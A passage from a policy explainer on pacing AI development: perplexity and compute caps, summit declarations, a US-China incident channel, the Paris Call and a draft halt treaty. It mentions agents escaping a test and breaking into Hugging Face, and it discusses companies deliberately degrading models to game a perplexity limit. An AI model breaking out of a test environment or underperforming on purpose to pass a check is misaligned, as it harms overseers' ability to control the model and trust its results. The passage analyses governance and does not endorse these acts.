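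Models quickly reach the top score on tests of particular skills, but perplexity can keep falling, so it remains useful for longer. It also captures improvements from both better methods and more computing power. OpenAI gave up some secrecy to make the proposal, because publishing the figures let competitors see its progress more clearly.

Companies can't yet compare their log-perplexity figures directly because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two companies' models predict the same passage equally well, each giving it a total log-probability of −200. If one model splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 325, their log-perplexities are 0.80 and 0.62. The second figure looks well past the window where Pachocki expects transformative abilities. Davidmanheim (2026) warns in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that a simple comparison would disadvantage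 Anthropic in this way, because its models use many more tokens per word.

Several OpenAI employees replied that this would be easy to correct, and they are right about the arithmetic. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens gives both companies the same score. The companies would still need to use the same test passage, and OpenAI is unlikely to give rivals its source code.

It's harder to correct for what perplexity leaves out. Reinforcement learning and other later training can make a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. If OpenAI had agreed in 2023 not to go much below GPT-4's perplexity, it could have made nearly all the progress between those two models without breaking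 the agreement. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph partly reflects how the company measured perplexity, and OpenAI admits that it used only a small amount of test data.

A company could also game the limit. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thinks it would be easy to make a model worse at predicting the test text while barely reducing the abilities the company cares about. The company might, for instance, leave similar text out of the training data. Davidmanheim thinks most other measures would be easier to game, but agrees that deliberate sabotage would work. Embedded evaluators could make cheating harder by keeping the test text secret and running the test themselves, though they would need access to the model before the company finished training it.

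Anthropic has said it prefers to test what models can do. Such tests measure danger more directly, but Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic hasn't named a specific alternative. He wants the company to publish its own perplexity figures or explain why they would be a poor measure. Even figures that can't be compared between companies would show how quickly each company's models were improving.

### Limits on computing power for research

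The AI Futures Project would limit the computing power used for AI research rather than the models that result. Companies would disclose how they use their computing power, auditors would check, and no more than 15 per cent could go to research. The group estimates that the cap would gain about a year. That is at the low end of the extra year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk, and far more than the few days the group expects from Anthropic's delay.

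The argument for capping the computing power used for experiments is that a limit on finished models lets research continue. A company could stop just short of an agreed perplexity, keep discovering better training methods, and leap ahead once the limit rose or the agreement broke down. Stein-Perlman adds that China might steal those methods, which could end the slowdown suddenly. A cap on experiments would slow the discoveries themselves, including those about the later stages of training that perplexity doesn't capture.

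Computing power is also easier to measure. Auditors can count chips, inspect records of what ran on them, and compare both with electricity use, though they would have to look for rented chips too. Deciding what counts as research would be harder, as it would be with Amodei's waiting period. A company might, for example, classify training a model on its customers' conversations as product maintenance.

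A cap on the share of computing power can also loosen over time without anyone cheating. Suppose a company has a million chips and uses half of them for research. The cap cuts its research from 500,000 chips to 150,000. If the company then doubles its total to serve more customers, it can use 300,000 for research. If its researchers also get twice as much out of each chip, those 300,000 do the work of 600,000, more than before the cap. The largest company would also have the largest research allowance, so smaller rivals might see the cap as a way of keeping them behind.

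How long this would take is uncertain. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, called perplexity "directionally much better than just compute" because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. The cap should slow some of those gains too, since researchers need computing power to find them. Auditors could use perplexity to check whether the cap was working. If a company's perplexity scores kept falling as fast as before, its researchers would probably be finding efficiencies fast enough to offset the cap, and the cap would have to be lower.

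The companies would risk legal trouble if they adopted either limit just by agreeing among themselves. Each limit would restrict how quickly competitors improve their products, which is what the subscribers are suing over. A cap on computing power might be especially easy to challenge in court because it would also save the companies money.

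## Agreements between states, 2023–2026

Governments can order their own developers to wait, which would spare the companies an antitrust case. They can also negotiate with other governments about foreign rivals that domestic law doesn't reach. By early December 2026, governments had signed several declarations, and the United States and China had agreed on a channel for reporting AI accidents to each other, but no government had promised another that it would slow AI development.

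### Four summits

Britain held the first summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Three more followed, each ending in a joint statement.

| Summit | Who signed | What states undertook | Does it touch pace? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | To identify shared risks, study them together and base policies on them | No |
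| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU; China attended but didn't sign the ministers' statement | To work on thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards | It could have |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60, including China and India, but not the US or Britain | To make AI open, inclusive and sustainable | No |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries and organisations, including the US and China | To widen access to AI and cooperate through voluntary schemes | No |

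None of these statements is legally binding, so a state that ignores one cannot be taken to court or fined for it. The texts are also so general that it would be hard to tell whether a state had ignored one.

Governments came closest to agreeing on a limit at the Seoul summit, where they said they would define the point at which a model becomes too dangerous. Had they agreed on such thresholds, they could later have told their developers to stop there. They meant to develop them before the Paris summit, but the Paris statement contains none, and the only thresholds to come out of Seoul were those that 16 companies promised to set for themselves. The politics had changed by the time governments met in Paris. Vice-President JD Vance warned the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry, while Britain complained that the statement contained too little about national security.

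The statements also gained signatures as they focused less on safety. That may be a coincidence, since the later hosts wanted to discuss other topics, but a government gives up very little by signing a statement in favour of wider access to AI.

### A binding treaty about something else

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The EU, Britain and the United States signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan signed later, but China hasn't.

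The treaty requires states to make sure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its duties apply fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each state can apply the same duties or address the risks in some other way. States don't have to apply the treaty to national security, and it doesn't cover national defence. It also largely exempts research on systems not yet in use, so a company could train a much stronger model without the treaty applying to it.

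A state that signs the treaty isn't bound by it until it ratifies. The treaty enters into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. A year after it opened for signature, too few states had ratified it. Once it is in force, states will report to a conference of the treaty's parties, which can discuss breaches but has no power to punish them.

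### A hotline between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have the most to gain from an agreement about pace, because nearly all the leading developers are in these two countries. On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). His proposal left out export controls on advanced chips. The two sides held their first AI dialogue during the same round of trade talks, according to Global Times (*China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

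President Xi Jinping visited Washington later that week, and both governments announced the channel on 25 and 26 September. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, which nearly match. The American statement refers to "SI incidents" because Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to AI. The quoted passages don't define an incident, set a deadline for reporting one or require either side to answer questions. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, describes the Chinese account of the summit as "light on details".

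The channel could still prevent a dangerous mistake. If a Chinese company's agents escaped from a test and broke into American networks, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Washington might take it for a deliberate attack, and a quick call from Beijing could help correct that impression. But a duty to report accidents doesn't oblige anyone to develop AI more slowly.

A hotline may lead to stronger agreements. Washington and Moscow set one up in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests within two months. But they didn't limit how many long-range missiles they had until 1972. AI is developing much too fast for a similar nine-year wait.

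Progress since September has been slow. On 11 November, Bessent still described the channel as something the US hoped to build with China, along with an exchange of norms for testing models, according to the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix (凤凰网, *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”*, 2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen eight days later. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI. They left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

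Bessent did announce one agreement afterwards, that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Biden and Xi had reached a similar agreement about nuclear weapons in 2024. These agreements restrict how armies use AI but don't limit how capable companies can make it.

### The Paris Call and the UN's proposal

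France tried to bring governments and companies into the same agreement. On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists that day's signatories as six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The Dutch government's list a day later also included Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. By 23 November Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

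*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign the call. Bessent still joined the discussion. xAI wasn't on the early lists of signatories either. OpenAI and Anthropic had therefore signed without several of their strongest competitors, and without the US government, which could compel those competitors to follow.

The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the full text. Some of it is more demanding than the summit statements:

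- Developers will build ways to shut down models under their control, "including during training and internal use".
- The signatories will create a common framework for evaluating frontier models, and publish findings that aren't sensitive in a standard format.
- They commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise.
- Governments will offer whistleblowers confidential channels for reporting systemic risks.

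The promise about shutdowns applies to the race to train models, which most earlier promises didn't cover. But it only requires a company to be able to stop. The text sets no conditions for stopping, and Stanciuc notes that the signatories share no risk limits. Strict compliance also means little where the authorities have set no strict standard. The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth.

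Governments hadn't entirely settled the wording of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Élysée's version and the Dutch version list verification among the areas that need immediate results, but the version on the Canadian prime minister's website leaves that word out.

Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres made a broader proposal, asking member states to begin discussing a common framework for managing AI risks. The framework would include shared safety measures and approaches to testing, standards, basic transparency, independent oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that couldn't otherwise take part, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wants states to finish the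 framework within a year.

Guterres also said that AI models' evolution "cannot go faster than the capacity to control their safety". That nearly defines pacing, though nothing on the list would enforce it. In September he had warned that voluntary pauses wouldn't solve the problem if they were isolated and nobody could verify them (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). The day after the Barbados summit, he told the Security Council that countries needed common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)).

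The UN has wider membership than any other forum. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July, had never taken part in any discussion of AI. But the General Assembly can't bind its members on a matter like this, and the Security Council can act only if neither the United States nor China vetoes. Trump had rejected global rules four days before the proposal, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December.

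### Spending the American lead

An American law can stop American companies from racing each other, but if it slows all of them and China keeps going, the government may come under pressure to relax it.

How long the law could last depends on the size of the lead. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that month that Chinese companies might be only months behind. Justin Lin, who then led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, thought a Chinese company had at most a 20 per cent chance of overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years. Hassabis and Lin could both be right, because Chinese companies could stay close behind for years without overtaking.

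These estimates mostly compare models that outsiders can test, so they leave out whatever companies on either side are holding back. They also predate the summer of 2026, when AI began to contribute much more to its own development. This change probably favours the country with more chips to run AI on, at least until someone steals or copies the results.

Suppose the United States leads China by seven months, and a new law halves the speed of American development while China continues at full speed. The American lead shrinks by half a month every month, so China draws level after 14 months. In that time, the Americans do seven months' worth of development and gain seven months for safety research. A milder law would use up the lead more slowly but gain the same seven months. On these assumptions, a country that slows down alone cannot gain more time than the length of its lead without falling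 behind.

The assumptions could be wrong in either direction. Chinese developers learn partly from what American companies publish and release, so they would have less to copy if those companies slowed down. If China's speed fell to 75 per cent in response to the American law, it would need 28 months to catch up, and the time gained would double to 14 months. But a thief who stole the newest American model could wipe out the lead overnight, which is a reason to improve security before slowing down.

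Seven months is less than the extra year or two that Amodei wants for safety work. He nonetheless argued in September that a coordinated strategy could gain that time without giving up the American lead. He would use export controls to lengthen the lead while seeking an understanding with China, though he accepts that compliance would be hard to verify. He rejects a full pause. In the November essay, he writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

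Lifland doesn't think researchers are within a year or two of knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI, so the AI Futures Project wants an early pause and a deal with China. If China seemed determined to race whatever the United States offered, American companies would resume development only as fast as they needed to stay ahead, while the government looked for ways to slow China down.

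The disagreement is over how long safety research will take and how far the United States can extend its lead, both of which are uncertain. Domestic law is probably enough if the research takes a few months, but if it takes five years, no plausible export control would extend the lead enough, and the United States would need China's agreement.

Export controls also create some tension in Amodei's plan. They make the lead longer, but they are one of China's main grievances about AI, and the progress the two governments made in September was on a proposal that avoided the subject. A defender of the controls could reply that China has more reason to negotiate if it is behind and can't easily catch up. Both may be true, in which case it would be important to decide what China would have to do for the controls to be relaxed.

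### A draft treaty with limits

Lifland points to several plans as a basis for a deal, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would go beyond pacing and halt the development of more capable general AI until people knew how to continue safely. Existing models would remain in use.

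The draft bans any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations and requires monitoring of runs above 10²². The upper limit is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes a model poses a systemic risk, and a hundredth of California's threshold. Companies passed the draft's upper limit several years ago, and the ban would prevent them from training a new model the size of GPT-4.

To enforce the limit, governments would track AI chips. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a declared site that inspectors could monitor. An H100 does roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. Sixteen would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so the draft can exempt groups that small. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would take about three days.

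A fixed limit on operations would weaken as training methods improved. If researchers made training three times as efficient every year, after two years 10²⁴ operations would achieve what originally took nine times as many. The draft therefore also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make cheating harder to detect. If a state broke the rules or never joined, the member states could respond with measures ranging from trade sanctions to sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on its data centres.

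The threat of force is meant to make cheating pointless, but a member might attack a data centre because of mistaken intelligence. It also isn't obvious that anyone would dare to attack one in a country with nuclear weapons. The draft acknowledges that governments don't currently have the political will to sign it. For now it is more useful as a way to work out what a serious limit would require.

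### What inspectors could check

| Method | What it can show | Is it ready? |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and electricity use | Where the largest data centres are, and roughly how big | Yes, but small or disguised sites can escape notice |
| Chipmakers' records and counts on site | How many chips a country has, and where | Mostly, for new chips; much harder for those already sold or smuggled |
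| Inspections, interviews and whistleblowers | Whether staff describe the same work as the records | Yes, if the state grants access and protects those who talk |
| Location checks built into chips | Whether a chip has moved from its declared site | Early versions exist, but a government might defeat them |
| Technical proof of what a chip computed | Whether it trained a model or served customers | Needs development |

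The first three methods would probably expose a very large secret training programme. A site with 10,000 H100s would be harder to detect, because it might draw only 10 to 15 megawatts, far less than the biggest AI data centres. Tracking every chip after it leaves the factory would help more than looking for buildings. Very few companies can make the most advanced chips, so relatively few factories would need monitoring under a treaty.

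Inspectors can't learn what chips are doing just by counting them. An operator could claim that its data centre was answering customers' questions while it trained a forbidden model. Researchers have proposed having chips record samples of their work, which inspectors could later rerun to check the operator's account. Nobody has shown that this would work against a government determined to cheat. For now, inspectors can confirm fairly reliably that chips are switched off, which suits a ban better than a slowdown in which most chips keep running.

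Banned research would be hardest to detect. A researcher can have an idea for a better training method without using many chips, and small experiments look much like ordinary work. Chip monitoring would limit how far anyone could test such an idea, but a treaty would otherwise depend on spies and insiders willing to talk.

### What a treaty adds to a promise

New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, shows how much even a well-monitored agreement depends on both sides wanting it. It was in force from 2011 until February 2026.

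| | New START | The institute's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Main limit | 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each | 10²⁴ operations in a training run |
| Monitoring | Up to 18 inspections a year, exchanges of data, satellites | Chip tracking, monitored sites, intelligence |
| Response to a breach | Talks; no penalty in the treaty | Sanctions, sabotage, military strikes |
| Leaving | Three months' notice | Possible, but the others could still act against dangerous AI work |

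Inspections under the New START nuclear treaty stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022. In February 2023, Russia suspended its participation. The United States called this a violation and stopped sharing some of its own data, but no court could enforce the treaty or fine Russia. The treaty then expired without a replacement. Under the White House accord with AI companies, a signatory can likewise stop complying and face only the consequences the others choose to impose.

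For most of its life, New START let each side see that the other was keeping to the limit, so neither had to build more warheads out of fear. This works only if each side can detect cheating soon enough to respond, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model of AI firms, and AI would leave much less time. A country needs years to enlarge a nuclear arsenal substantially, so a missed inspection is rarely decisive, whereas the hidden data centre in the example needed three days.

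Even without penalties, a treaty can cover more developers than a company pledge, because a government that agrees to a limit can impose it by law on every company in its territory, including those that made no pledge. An agreement between the United States and China could cover xAI, Meta and DeepSeek, as well as government laboratories, which company pledges do not cover.

A developer could then avoid the treaty by moving its training to a country that hadn't joined. Macron has suggested making access to markets conditional on accepting the Paris Call's principles, allAfrica reports. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, did something similar. It restricted trade in the banned chemicals with countries that stayed out, and every country eventually joined. For AI, advanced chips would be the obvious thing to withhold, but the United States already withholds many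 of them from China, so it would have to restore China's access to some of them as a reward for joining.
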